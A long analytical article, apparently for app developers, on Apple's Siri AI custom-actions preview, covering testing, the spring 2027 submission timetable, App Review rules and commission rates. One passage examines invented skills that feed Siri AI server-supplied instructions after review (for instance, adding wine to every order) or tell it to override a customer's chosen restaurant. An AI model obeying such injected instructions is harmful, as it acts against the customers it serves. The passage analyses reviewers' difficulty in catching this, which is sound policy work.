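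Developers can test in two stages, according to Gubarenko's notes. They start with App Intents Testing, which checks the parts that should behave the same way every time. The restaurant could confirm that its intent books a table for four when given the number four, and that its branches appear in Spotlight. If this stage fails, the fault is in the restaurant's own code.

In the second stage, Siri Evaluations, the developer writes sample requests and checks which tools or skills Siri AI calls and in what order. The restaurant might try "Get us in on Friday, there'll be four of us" and "Can you squeeze in one more?" The second request should change an existing booking, so the model would fail the test if it made a new booking for one person. The developer could then reword the descriptions and try again. AI Strides advised testing requests both with the app on screen and in the background.

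Siri Evaluations does not use a second language model to grade the answers, so a developer who wants to know whether Siri AI's reply to the customer was clear or polite will have to read it. Apple has a separate framework for grading with a model, intended for developers who build their own features on Apple's models.

Xcode also has a Siri Integration Advisor, which gives feedback on how a developer has set up an integration, and ready-made skills that let AI programming assistants add Siri support to an app and test it. These should make it cheaper for a small firm to try the preview. They can't predict how its customers will phrase their requests, so the restaurant would do well to collect real examples from its phone bookings.

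Requests with many steps need the most testing because an error at any step can make the whole request fail. If Siri AI made the right choice 95% of the time at each of four steps, it would complete the whole request correctly about 81% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and Apple has not said what success rate developers should aim for.

The engineers did not say how often to repeat the tests. Siri's behaviour may change during the preview, so a request that works in December could fail in a later beta even if the app hasn't changed. The restaurant should keep its sample requests and run them again after each update, though usage limits may restrict how often it can do this. When a developer asked whether the limits for Siri Evaluations and Siri AI were tied to the developer or to the end user, the engineers had no definite answer and suggested asking on Apple's forum.

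## Why the actions cannot ship yet, and the timetable to spring

Developers can run a custom action on their own devices by installing the app from Xcode, which signs it as a development copy. The only other people who can use the action are internal testers. External testers can't, even if they have installed the same 27.3 beta. Apple has said it will start accepting these apps in spring 2027, but it has not explained the wait.

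### Testing with colleagues only

TestFlight allows up to 100 internal and 10,000 external testers per app, so limiting tests to internal testers excludes most of the people a developer would normally ask. Internal testers need a role on the developer's account with Apple. A restaurant might give roles to its managers and the agency that programmed its app, but it is unlikely to give one to a regular diner.

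The restriction is hardest on developers who work alone. Suppose one person makes an app for basketball coaches. She wrote the description of each action, so she knows which words are likely to work and will tend to use them. She needs to hear requests from coaches, who don't know those words. She could add a few coaches to her account, but Apple designed account roles for people who work on the app. It would be simpler to hand a coach her own phone and write down what the coach says to it.

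A large bank can easily fill its 100 places with staff from different branches who speak in different ways. Its difficulty is more likely to be legal, because its lawyers can't approve a service under terms Apple hasn't published. The bank could finish testing in February and still be unable to decide on a launch. If the solo developer's code is ready, she can read the terms the day they appear and submit her app that evening.

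Both have to send ordinary updates to the App Store in the meantime. AI Strides reported that the integrations "do not yet work in App Store versions". That could mean Apple rejects an update containing a custom action, or accepts the update but the action does nothing. Until Apple clarifies this, a developer would be safer keeping the preview work in a separate copy of the code, so that it doesn't delay an urgent bug fix.

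Developers in the European Union can test even less. In the Apple forum thread *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, one of them cited Apple's 8 June statement that developers there cannot test or use the new features in their iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch apps. The developer sells to customers in several markets and wanted to check on real devices whether Siri AI finds the right intent, fills in the details, and handles errors and confirmations. Apple's automated tests cover only parts of this.

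That question dates from August, before the preview. Custom actions make the problem worse because they depend more on how Siri AI interprets a request, and Apple has not tested them in advance. The June statement did not mention the Mac, so a European developer whose app also has a Mac version may be able to test on the Mac. A firm with only an iPhone app would need a colleague outside the EU to test it.

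### "A few months" and "in the spring"

The two timings that Quintet reported, "a few months" for customers and "in the spring" for submissions, don't quite match. Many people would take "a few months" from early November to mean February, but astronomical spring starts on 20 March, four and a half months after the announcement, and ends three months later. A restaurant's customers can't use the booking action until Apple accepts the restaurant's app, so the spring timing applies to them. "A few months" may refer partly to Apple's own apps, which don't have to wait for submissions to open.

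Apple must still review the actions after submissions open. It usually reviews an ordinary update within a day or two, so the first custom actions could reach customers the same week. But these reviews may take longer, because reviewers will be applying new policies to a kind of feature they haven't handled before, and many developers will probably submit at once. A restaurant can't count on having the action working by a particular date, such as Mother's Day in May.

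Apple has used "spring" loosely before. In January 2021 it said that a new privacy rule, which made apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, would take effect in "early spring". It began enforcing the rule on 26 April. By that standard, submissions could open in May 2027 and still count as spring.

| Event | Expected date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of iOS 27.3 | December or January | Press report and a journalist's estimate |
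| Terms and usage policies | None given | Apple says they are still to come |
| App Store submissions open | Spring 2027 | Apple's statement |
| First custom actions reach customers | Spring 2027 at the earliest | Follows from the submission date |

### The 27.3 release will not open submissions

Apple normally starts accepting apps built for a new software version about a week before it releases that version to the public. Under that practice, developers could have submitted custom actions with the final version of iOS 27.3, but Apple set a later time for them.

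Voorhees drew the same distinction after attending Apple's online sessions for developers. He wrote that iOS 27.3 will let developers customise how Siri displays information from their apps, and that custom actions and skills will follow in the spring. Until then, Apple will let developers release only part of what they can build with the 27.3 tools.

He expected iOS 27.3 in January "if history is any indicator", while MacDailyNews reported a December release. December looks somewhat more likely, because Apple's numbered updates are coming earlier than usual this year. iOS 27.2 came out on 26 October, whereas iOS 18.2 came out on 11 December 2024. The difference matters little for custom actions, since both dates are well before spring.

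It is less clear whether Apple will tie the opening to a later version. The .4 update has often arrived in March, as iOS 17.4 did on 5 March 2024 and iOS 18.4 did on 31 March 2025. Submissions could therefore open with iOS 27.4, but if Apple keeps up this year's faster pace, that version could be out by February and the spring release might be iOS 27.5.

Apple has not named a version for the opening, and it could open submissions without a new release by changing what the App Store accepts. Developers should watch for a notice from Apple rather than treat the arrival of iOS 27.4 as the signal. Customers may need to install another update before the actions work, so a restaurant should allow for that before it advertises the feature.

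### Why Apple is making developers wait

Apple has not said why it is waiting until spring. Possible reasons are that its policies are unfinished and that the interface may change, as Apple has warned.

The unfinished policies are the best-supported explanation. Developers can send an app to internal TestFlight testers without review, but App Review has to check the first build before external testers can have it. Apple's preview allows internal testing but stops before the stage that requires review, as one would expect if the reviewers do not yet have rules to apply.

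The clue is inconclusive because the same boundary also limits the number of testers. Custom actions run partly on Apple's servers, and allowing each app 10,000 testers instead of 100 could greatly increase the load. Apple already rations some server-based features, so it may want to measure demand before it admits more testers. But it has not cited capacity as a reason, and if capacity were the only problem, it could have allowed a few hundred external testers per app.

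Apple is probably waiting in part because the interface may still change. If Apple renamed a label or altered how Siri AI fills in a field after the restaurant had released its app, bookings could fail until the restaurant updated it. During the preview, the same change would inconvenience only developers. Waiting until spring lets Apple revise the interface after iOS 27.3 without breaking apps that customers already use.

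But this doesn't fully explain the delay. Apple could have settled the interface in the final version of iOS 27.3, as it usually does with new programming features. Siri's behaviour will also keep changing after the spring as Apple improves the models, so at some point Apple has to let developers sell apps that depend on a changing system.

Doubts about reliability are another plausible reason for the delay, since Apple has not tested custom actions the way it has tested schemas. AI Strides considered the decisive test to be whether Siri AI reliably chooses and coordinates actions once customers have them.

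If reliability were the main reason, though, keeping external testers out would be odd. Unlike colleagues, who know what an app can do and what its features are called, outsiders would ask for things in ways nobody had planned for. Apple would need that evidence to improve Siri AI before a public launch. It may be getting some of it from its own apps, 15 of which are gaining similar abilities. Apple can learn from those apps how people ask for a photo or a file, but less about how they ask to order dinner.

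Apple may want to give developers time to prepare. In September 2020 it postponed its tracking rule to the following year, saying developers needed time to make changes, although iOS 14 already included the necessary software. Apple also has a commercial reason to wait for more apps. Several of the largest companies were missing or barely present when Siri AI launched in September, and a spring launch with hundreds of working integrations would make a better impression.

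That would be a good reason to delay the launch for customers, but a weaker reason to refuse submissions. Apple could accept apps early, review them and release the new actions together on a fixed day. Developers would know before the launch whether their apps had passed. Because Apple won't open submissions until spring, developers will build for months without knowing whether it will approve their apps.

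Several of these causes probably contribute to the delay, with the policies determining the earliest possible date. Developers can limit the problems caused by an unstable interface or unreliable results by keeping the first version simple and testing it often, but no one outside Apple can do much about the unpublished terms.

### What had changed by mid-November

Apple held its online sessions for developers the week it opened the preview. Going by Voorhees's notes of 6 November, the sessions added technical detail but no firmer date. Tsai's collection of Apple's statements and developers' reactions, published on 11 November, contained no terms, opening date or extension to external testers.

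The most useful early sign would be Apple opening custom actions to external testers. That would mean App Review had begun to look at them and that at least a draft of the rules probably existed. The restaurant could also try the booking action with real diners. Apple has not promised this step and could go straight from internal testing to the App Store.

Published terms would be a stronger sign, since Apple needs them before it can accept submissions. An opening in March is realistic if they appear in January or February, but developers still waiting for them in late April should expect May or June. A new beta of iOS 27.3 is a much weaker sign, because Apple can keep improving the software without settling the policies.

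Apple has started testing early before, and the release still came late. In November 2024 it let developers test a way to make onscreen content available to Siri. AppleInsider's *Developers can begin work on an app intent system* reported that this would help make Siri more aware of context in a later release, and its headline mentioned a smarter Siri in 2025. Customers did not get that Siri until September 2026. This time, developers can at least watch Siri AI carry out their actions.

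### Reports of a more agentic Siri

Within a week of opening the preview, Apple was reported to be planning a more ambitious, agentic Siri, which would take on longer tasks and decide more of the steps itself. *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* (Chawake, 2026) said that it could arrive as early as 2027 and that John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, was pressing engineers to speed up their AI plans.

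AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) appeared a day earlier, on Sunday 8 November. It described Apple as "exploring" ways to make Siri more useful and keep up with rival AI apps. Both articles may be based on reporting by Mark Gurman, whose Bloomberg newsletter comes out on Sundays, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. Apple has not announced an agentic Siri.

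AppleInsider also gave its article a second headline, which says that Siri AI "can already control your apps" and that Apple wants it to do more. The first headline suggests that a new stage of Siri AI is due in spring, but the second is compatible with Apple merely opening the App Store to what developers are testing now. This evidence is too weak to justify planning for a major Siri upgrade in spring.

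Pressure from Ternus could help or hinder the spring opening. As a chief executive who wants faster progress, he is unlikely to welcome a delay to something Apple has promised publicly. But he may also want the engineers who must finish custom actions to work on the next version of Siri. A more independent Siri would also raise harder questions about what it may do without asking, and Apple might want to settle them before it publishes any terms.

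The reports give developers a modest reason to continue with the preview. An assistant that carries out longer tasks still needs a dependable way to book the table, and a well-tested intent is probably the best one available. Work on intents could lose some value if Apple instead designed Siri to operate apps by reading the screen and pressing buttons, as a person does. Siri AI could then use the restaurant's existing booking page, although a redesign might cause errors.

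## Which App Store rules already cover Siri actions

The App Review Guidelines have no rule on Siri AI or app skills, but they have one on the older Siri and several general rules that apply to everything in an app. These rules are enough to settle whether a restaurant may offer a booking action, but give much less guidance on what it may write in a skill.

Apple has revised the Guidelines at least twice since the 6 February 2026 edition, apparently without changing the rules on Siri (2.5.11) or sharing personal data (5.1.2). Neither rule appears in the summary of the June revision by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the seven entries in Apple's list of changes for 16 October, and neither rule is among them. ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines*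 records minor edits throughout the October text, such as "for example" in place of "e.g.", so the February wording may be out of date in small details.

### The rule on Siri

Rule 2.5.11 in Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, "SiriKit and Shortcuts", has three parts. The first limits an app to intents that it can handle without another app and that "users would expect from the stated functionality". Apple's example is a meal planner, which should not offer an intent to start a workout even if the planner works with a fitness app. A restaurant app could therefore offer bookings and orders, but an intent to call a taxi home would be doubtful.

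The second part covers the words an app registers with Siri. Any alternative name must relate directly to the app or the company, so a restaurant can't register "dinner" or a rival's name. This rule matters less for custom actions, since customers ask for those in their own words.

Under the third part, developers should resolve a request as directly as they can and may not put "ads or other marketing between the request and its fulfillment". An app may ask the customer to choose between options only when the task requires it. For example, it may ask which branch the customer wants if there are several, but not whether they would like to join a loyalty scheme.

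Apple introduced App Intents in 2022 but has not added the name to this rule. Apple could probably still apply the rule to a custom action easily, because intents built with that framework also appear in Shortcuts, and the rule's third part covers any "Siri request". The rule is harder to apply to a skill, because a skill is neither an intent nor a registered phrase, and only the third part covers how an app should behave during a request.

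Apple also applies guideline 2.5.11 during notarization, its check on apps distributed outside the App Store in the European Union and Japan. The advertising ban would therefore still apply if a restaurant in Japan moved its iPhone app to another marketplace.

### Personal data and other companies' AI

Under rule 5.1.2, a developer needs permission before using or sharing someone's personal data. The developer must also disclose any sharing with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. Apple extended its disclosure requirements to AI when it revised the rules on 13 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure*.

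Suppose a customer tells Siri AI that one guest has a severe nut allergy, and the restaurant's app passes the note to an outside company's language model, which turns it into instructions for the kitchen. The rule plainly covers this, so the restaurant has to explain the arrangement and get permission before it sends the first note. That would be easier on a screen in the app than during a spoken request. The restaurant also can't add the allergy to a marketing profile later without further consent, because 5.1.2 requires it before data is reused for a new purpose.

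It is less clear whether Siri AI itself counts as third-party AI, because the rule doesn't define a third party. When the app returns a booking, the details go to a system that Apple runs on models from Google. Apple probably doesn't mean its own assistant, since the customer chose to use it and Apple asks developers to connect to it, but a bank's lawyers might want Apple to confirm that in writing.

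### Hidden features and the October changes

In the February edition, rule 2.3.1(a) bans "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". It also requires developers to describe each new feature specifically in their notes to the reviewer and make it available for testing. "Added Siri support" would probably fail as too generic. "Customers can book, change or cancel a table by asking Siri AI", followed by a few sample requests, would be much safer. Apple may require more in the spring.

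Before then, a reviewer might object to the booking action as "dormant" if the restaurant left it in an ordinary December update, because Siri AI could not use it yet. The developer could answer that the intent also runs in Shortcuts. A skill has no second use like that in the app, which is another reason to keep preview work out of current releases.

Reviewers can also easily misunderstand an action that has no button on any screen. In the forum thread *Waited Almost a Month, Only to Get Rejected for “Hidden Features”*, a developer whose social alarm clock app Apple had rejected under guideline 2.3.1(a) listed App Intents among its features. The complaint doesn't establish that the intents caused the rejection.

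Apple added rule 2.5.19 on 16 October. According to *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策。開発者ごと追放することが決定、App Store審査ガイドラインに追加* (2026), from the Japanese phone site すまほん!!, the rule repeats the ban on hidden, dormant and undocumented features. It also lets Apple remove an app and close the developer's account for any attempt to conceal such features in the app's compiled code, for instance by scrambling the code.

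In its announcement, Apple aimed the rule at apps that misrepresent their purpose during review and turn out to have a harmful purpose after approval. Rijo treats the rule as existing policy in a new place. As すまほん!! reports it, the text is narrower than the announcement in one respect. It covers features a developer hides but doesn't separately ban changing what an app does after approval.

*Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Wired investigation that found a network of more than 400 domains and apps, many posing as language tutors or workout coaches. When someone downloaded one of the apps, it contacted a server that controlled whether that person saw tools for making explicit images. One apparent trigger was arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms, which an Apple reviewer would not normally do.

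Tsai concludes that App Review can't prevent this kind of deception and can "only police deceptive behavior after the fact". Apple would point out that last year it blocked over 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse, but those figures don't include the apps that got through.

Apple changed rule 1.2 on the same day. The rule used to cover "user-generated content", and now expressly includes apps for creating content with AI. It also lists nonconsensual intimate imagery among the problems such apps present. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, found that Apple's announcement doesn't quite match the rule. In the announcement, Apple tells developers to "proactively prevent and remove" such images. The rule requires a filter, a way to report offensive content, the ability to block abusive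 users and published contact details. It also makes developers responsible for removing content that breaks the rules, and those who fail to act after a warning may breach Apple's code of conduct.

A photo editor that lets people alter pictures through Siri AI is affected, but a booking action isn't. The editor's developer could easily leave a gap by filtering only what people type on the app's own screen, because a spoken request will bypass that filter. The developer should put the filter in the code that produces the image, which runs however the request arrives.

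### Four invented actions

The four cases below are a booking, a promotion, a skill that favours the developer's own service, and a skill that changes after approval. Each of the last three needs to be split into versions, because a small change in the design gives a different answer.

| Invented action or skill | Under the existing text | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Book a table | Permitted | 2.5.11, 2.3.1(a) |
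| Promote a tasting menu before making the booking | Forbidden | 2.5.11 |
| Promote the menu after making the booking | Unclear; forbidden if the action runs in an extension | 2.5.11, 4.4 |
| Tell Siri AI to prefer the firm's own delivery service inside its own app | Permitted | No rule against it |
| Tell Siri AI to prefer the firm's app over other apps | Unclear | 2.5.11, 5.6.3 |
| Change a skill in an app update | Permitted, subject to review | 2.3.1(a), 2.5.19 |
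| Change a skill's effect from a server | Forbidden if it hides a feature; otherwise unclear | 2.5.19, 2.5.2 |

People expect a restaurant app to book tables, so a booking action passes guideline 2.5.11 if the app can complete it without another app. It would fail if the customer also had to install a separate booking company's app. The app can contact that company's servers, but this would send the customer's name and phone number to a third party, so 5.1.2 would apply. Apple expects working servers and a demonstration account during review. The restaurant should set up a test branch, because a reviewer might otherwise reserve a real table.

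Whether the rule forbids a promotion depends on when it appears. If a customer asks for a table and the action offers to add the tasting menu at 20% off before booking, that puts marketing between the request and its fulfilment. If the customer had asked about tonight's offers, the same information would be the answer, and the rule would not forbid it.

The restaurant's app might instead confirm the table first and then mention the menu. The wording of 2.5.11 doesn't cover this, because the app has already fulfilled the request. But rule 4.4 bans marketing in extensions, and the developer may have put the booking intent in an extension to make it start faster. Read literally, the rules would bar the app from mentioning the menu through an extension but might allow it through the main app, even though the customer would hear the same sentence. Apple surely did not intend that result. Rule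 2.5.18 confines display advertising to the main app, but it isn't clear that a spoken line counts as display advertising.

For the third case, suppose the restaurant also delivers meals and its app offers a choice between its own drivers and an outside courier. A skill could tell Siri AI to suggest the restaurant's own drivers first. Businesses often make choices like this about their own apps, and the Guidelines don't prohibit it.

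The skill might go further and include an instruction for Siri AI to use this app whenever anyone wants food, even if the person names another restaurant. Rule 2.5.11 is the closest match. It bans registering generic terms and other companies' names as vocabulary, but a skill doesn't register any vocabulary. Rule 5.6.3 forbids manipulating the App Store experience, including "referrals to your app". Siri AI is not the App Store, so Apple would have to interpret the rule broadly to apply it here. Apple could also use its general ban on manipulative practices.

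A reviewer would probably reject an instruction to override the customer's choice, whichever rule they cited. Milder wording is harder to judge. Siri AI chooses skills by their descriptions, so a developer has a reason to write "for any meal, anywhere" even when "for group bookings at our branches" would be accurate. Such a broad description might be an attempt to take other firms' customers or just careless writing.

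The fourth case begins with a skill that App Review has approved. Developers ordinarily change a skill by submitting an app update, so Apple gets to see the new version.

A developer could also change the skill's effect without editing the file. The approved version might have Siri AI call an action named "today's advice" and follow whatever it returns. That text would come from the restaurant's server, and the restaurant could rewrite it every hour. The restaurant might use it one day to tell Siri AI that the kitchen closes early, and the next day to have Siri AI add a bottle of wine to every order.

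Rule 2.5.19 would cover the wine if the developer had concealed the feature from Apple. Rule 2.5.2 may not apply. It forbids an app to "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features", and a paragraph of English is not code in the usual sense, although a language model may act on it much as a computer acts on a program. Apple's rules for the Mac App Store also bar downloaded "resources" that "significantly change the app from what we see during the review process", so the Mac version of the restaurant's app could break a rule that the iPhone version does not.

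The message about the kitchen looks harmless, and Apple surely doesn't want an app update every time a restaurant changes its hours. The only distinction in the text between that message and the wine is whether the developer hid something.

### Why skills are hard to review

A reviewer can read a short skill in a minute or two, which isn't possible with compiled code. Apple could also search every skill automatically for the names of other companies or suspiciously broad descriptions. But the reviewer can't tell from reading the instructions what Siri AI will do with them.

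A skill might include the line "Help the customer plan the whole evening." If a user asks for a table for four, Siri AI might book it and stop, but if the user asks for an anniversary dinner, it might also search for flowers and find a bouquet from a florist's app that has put its products in the Spotlight index. A reviewer whose test phone doesn't have the florist's app would never see this happen, and the florist's developer couldn't have predicted it.

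An app with the maximum of 40 custom actions has 1,560 possible sequences of two different actions, and two such apps on the same phone have 6,320 between them. Most of these make no sense and Siri AI would never try them, but a reviewer can't tell from the text alone which ones it will try.

Even an unchanged skill can produce new results, because Apple will keep updating the models. The restaurant's instructions might pass review in April and lead Siri AI to book the wrong branch in September. Rule 2.5.19 is written for developers who know what their app does and hide it. In this case, the developer may have described the skill honestly and not expected the mistake. Apple would need to determine whether the instructions were bad or the model misinterpreted them before it punished anyone.

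Apple could require developers to submit sample requests with each skill. It could then run them on phones with several competing apps installed, and again after each major change to Siri AI. This would probably catch careless skills and crude attempts to take over other apps' requests, but not a developer whose server sends harmless advice during review and something else afterwards, which is the weakness the apps in Wired's investigation exploited.

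### A new rule or a longer 2.5.11

Apple has sometimes updated its App Review Guidelines for new features and sometimes not. It wrote rule 2.5.11 for SiriKit. MacStories quoted the rule in an article on the Guidelines, which also had a section on stickers, then a new feature. In June 2018 Apple widened the rule to cover Shortcuts, but it left the heading unchanged when it introduced App Intents.

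The case for extending 2.5.11 is that its principles already suit custom actions. Under the rule, an app should offer only the actions people expect of it, handle requests itself and not interrupt them with advertising. Apple could add "App Intents" to the heading and extend the advertising ban to the moments after a task, and developers would still have a rule they know. Apple could make these changes quickly, which matters if submissions are to open in the spring.

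Skills are the best argument for a separate rule. Apple would have to explain how far a skill may steer Siri AI towards one company's service, whether the developer may change the skill's effect from a server, and what evidence the developer must supply. These matters don't fit naturally in 2.5.11, which covers intents and vocabulary. Its instruction to avoid unnecessary questions may also need an exception for actions that Siri AI should confirm first.

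Apple might prefer to keep the text vague. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review whom Tsai quoted, said he wrote the Guidelines and kept them "gray on purpose" to give reviewers room to judge new kinds of apps and to avoid giving bad actors a rulebook to argue with. That reasoning applies well to skills, which nobody has reviewed before.

But Shoemaker thinks vague rules work only if reviewers tell developers what they did wrong. He described an AI photo developer whose account Apple closed with a letter that named no app, date or specific offence. He also said that App Review began closing accounts itself around the middle of 2026, whereas a separate fraud team did this in his time. Shoemaker is judging from outside Apple, and the letter may not contain everything Apple knew. Even so, a small firm experimenting with the wording of a skill could lose every app it sells, so it has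 reason to want clear limits.

Apple could also put the new terms somewhere other than the Guidelines. In the forum thread *Are there specific developer integration terms or agreements for Siri*, the developer of a staff scheduling app asked whether Siri had its own contract terms, which their company's lawyers wanted to see. The developer had found only Section J of the Apple Developer Program License Agreement, and pointed out that Apple Maps has separate terms. The thread shows no reply from Apple. Apple says "terms and usage policies" are still to come, and that phrase would fit a document like the Maps terms at least as well as a new numbered guideline.

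Apple will most likely make a light edit to 2.5.11 for actions and publish a longer policy elsewhere for skills. It did something similar this year with creative assets, the large promotional images and videos for App Store listings. It previewed them in June, published detailed advice and templates in August, and added a short rule, 2.3.14, in October. Rijo noted that the rule refers developers to that advice. If Apple follows the same order again, developers will see guidance on skills some weeks before the rule that enforces it.

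### No new entitlement

The Guidelines describe entitlements as a way to offer features "not generally available to developers" for limited uses, such as audio apps for CarPlay, Apple's in-car system. Developers must also apply for an entitlement to use a different web browser engine. This lets Apple ask who the developer is and what the app is for before it grants access.

Apple requires no new entitlement for the preview, as Rijo reported. If that continues in the spring, Apple will have no separate list of approved Siri AI developers, and a restaurant won't have to justify its booking action before building it. Apple will then have to rely on App Review or customer complaints to catch developers who abuse the system.

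The written rules also matter more because there is no entitlement. An entitlement would let Apple approve a hospital's appointment action and refuse a gambling company's without publishing a general principle. Instead, Apple needs rules that a reviewer can apply to any app. This is another reason to expect new text on skills, which the existing rules cover least.

Apple can penalize developers without closing their accounts. Under its push notification rule, developers may send promotions only to customers who have agreed to receive them, and those who abuse the service may lose access to it. Under a similar rule for Siri AI, Apple could remove a restaurant app's custom actions and leave the rest of the app on sale.

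Apple doesn't have to keep the preview's terms in the spring. It could let any app offer bookings but require an entitlement for riskier actions, such as moving money between bank accounts. A bank that had already built and tested such an action would then have to apply for permission.

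## Charges, the choice between competing apps, and customer data

Under Apple's current rules, the commission on a sale depends on what the customer buys and how they pay, and generally not on whether the sale began with Siri AI.

### A $40 meal and a $10 subscription

Apple takes no commission on physical goods or on services that people receive outside an app. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives groceries from Tesco's app and rides from Uber's as examples, and notes that these sellers can choose their own payment processor. Apple does charge commission, usually between 15% and 30%, on digital goods and services such as games, films and app subscriptions. Apple says most developers pay it no commission, Reuters' Mike Scarcella reported.

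If a customer asks Siri AI for a $40 meal and the restaurant's app charges the card saved in the customer's account, Apple gets nothing. The restaurant still pays its card processor about $1.46, at a common US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, just as it would if the customer had ordered through the app's menu.

Suppose a basketball coach asks Siri AI to subscribe her to an app's library of drills for $10 a month. The drills are digital, so the developer would normally sell them through Apple In-App Purchase, Apple's payment system. In the United States, Apple keeps $3 a month for the first year and $1.50 a month after that. The developer therefore receives $84 of the $120 the coach pays in the first year and $102 of the $120 she pays in the second. A developer in Apple's Small Business Program, for those earning up to $1 million a year from the App Store, pays Apple 15%, or $1.50 a month, from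 the start.

One restaurant could sell both kinds of product. A $10 monthly membership that covers delivery probably falls in the same category as the meals, while one that unlocks cooking videos in the app is digital.

Apple's share of a digital subscription also varies with the place and the method of payment. These are the monthly amounts on $10, before taxes and card fees:

| Place and method of payment | First year | Later years | Small Business Program |
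|---|---|---|---|
| US, In-App Purchase | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| US, website reached by a link, now | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| US, the same, under Apple's proposal | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| UK, In-App Purchase | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| EU, In-App Purchase | $2.60 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| EU, another processor inside the app | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| EU, website reached by a link | $1.50 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

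### The European Union since October

Apple (2026) announced the EU rates on 18 August. They took effect on 1 October, replacing several overlapping sets of terms with a single set. If the coach pays through In-App Purchase, it doesn't matter that she asked aloud, but it could matter a good deal if she pays on the developer's website.

Apple's *Payment options on the App Store in the EU* defines an "actionable link" as one that people can tap, click or scan, and does not mention speech. Apple charges the website commission when an app uses such a link, and only on sales within seven days of the tap.

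If Siri AI displays the developer's link and the coach taps it, Apple can charge 15%. If Siri AI only tells her that the subscription is cheaper on the website, and she types in the address herself, there is no actionable link and, on a literal reading, Apple can't charge a commission. If she says "open their website" and Siri AI does so, she hasn't tapped anything, but Apple would surely argue that her request was equivalent to tapping a link.

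Under Apple's earlier contract, the *Alternative Terms Addendum for Apps in the EU*, the seven days began when the customer tapped "Continue" on a notice shown before they left the app. Apple still requires a notice that customers are dealing with the developer, not Apple. It could start the seven days at that notice for spoken requests too, but customers can now choose not to see the notice again.

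If a subscription begins within the seven days, Apple also takes its commission on the renewals, according to Subscription Insider's *Apple Sets New EU App Store Fees*. A coach who stayed subscribed for three years would cost a standard developer $42 in commission if her request counted as a link, and nothing if it didn't.

For now this mainly concerns Mac apps, because Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Developers still have to think about it early, because Apple makes them keep their chosen payment options for 12 months. Anyone who chose on 1 October 2026 is committed until well after the spring opening.

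### The United Kingdom and the return visit

Apple still bans UK apps from steering customers to other ways of paying for digital goods, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The CMA’s Steering Fee Framework for Apple and Google*. ConductAtlas's July copy of the rule forbids buttons, external links and "other calls to action". If the drill app had Siri AI say "It's cheaper on our website", that would almost certainly count as a call to action. A coach in London would have to subscribe through In-App Purchase, and Apple would take its usual share.

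*Apple's UK developer terms extend App Store cut to 7-day return visits* (Rijo, 2026), a report from September, seems to contradict this. It describes a contract that lets Apple take a share of a second sale as well if a customer taps a link, then comes back to the website within seven days without using a link and buys again. Rijo's source was a LinkedIn post by a co-founder of the company xigxag about a clause on page 102 of the 114-page agreement.

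The clause may well be the European one. Apple put its new EU terms in an attachment to its general developer agreement, so a British developer could receive them without being subject to them in the UK. The seven-day period matches, and a UK fee on links would make little sense while Apple forbids the links.

The return visit does matter in the EU, where the terms cover sales made within seven days of a tap. A coach in Berlin might tap the link on Monday but not subscribe. If she asked Siri AI on her Mac to open the website on Thursday and subscribed then, Apple could claim its 15% because of Monday's tap.

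In June the UK's CMA proposed letting apps steer customers elsewhere, with any fee to Apple set below its existing commission. Apple also could not charge developers for services they don't use, according to a summary quoted in Tsai's *UK CMA Proposals for External Payments and NFC* (2026). Apple called the plan "highly intrusive" and said it amounted to price regulation, according to iClarified's *Apple Tells UK Regulator App Store Proposals Constitute Price Regulation* (2026). The CMA published the consultation responses in August.

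If the CMA adopts the proposal, Siri AI could become part of the argument over the fee. A developer without any Siri integration could refuse to pay towards the assistant more easily than one whose customers subscribe by asking Siri AI.

### The United States after *Epic v. Apple*

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, won a court order in 2021 requiring Apple to let US apps direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple permitted the links but charged standard apps 27% of purchases made within seven days of a customer tapping one, according to *U.S. Developers Can Now Offer Non-App Store Purchasing Option* (2024). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt in 2025 and banned any commission on such sales. That December an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but reversed the outright ban, so Apple can argue for a smaller fee.

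The commission on linked sales is zero until the judge approves a rate, as eWeek's *Apple Wants Up to 15% of External App Purchases* noted. On 13 August Apple asked for 15% from standard apps, 10% on subscription renewals and from some partner programmes, and 5% from small businesses, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple proposes commissions of up to 15% for off-App Store purchases*. Subscription Insider's *Apple Proposes 15% Year-One Link-Out Fee, 10% on Subscription Renewals* (2026) clarified that the lower rate would apply after a subscription's first year, not at its first monthly renewal.

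Card fees would take much of the saving. At the card rate used for the meal, processing a $10 payment costs 59 cents. A standard developer would pay $2.09 a month on a linked subscription in its first year, compared with $3 through In-App Purchase. In later years the link would cost $1.59 a month, slightly more than the $1.50 for In-App Purchase.

While the fee is zero, it doesn't matter to a US developer whether a spoken request counts as a link. If the court approves Apple's proposal, the difficulty in the EU terms will also arise in the US, unless the court's order defines a link more broadly.

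An action that charged a saved card for the drills without sending the coach elsewhere to pay would be riskier. The US exception lets apps direct customers to another way of paying, but it doesn't clearly let an app run its own checkout for digital goods, which this action would in effect do.

The court may not decide the fee before the spring window. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to consider one question, about the contempt finding, and will hear argument on 11 January 2027, according to the docket in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). The justices refused to pause the fee proceedings in the meantime. The companies are still exchanging evidence in those proceedings, and Apple has until 8 December to produce a sample of documents it withheld, according to Levytam's *Judge Orders Apple to Produce 3,200-Document Sample for Epic Games* (2026). The companies could also settle. 9to5Mac's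 *Apple seeks settlement talks with Epic Games in new court filing* reported in August that Apple was willing to explore a settlement.

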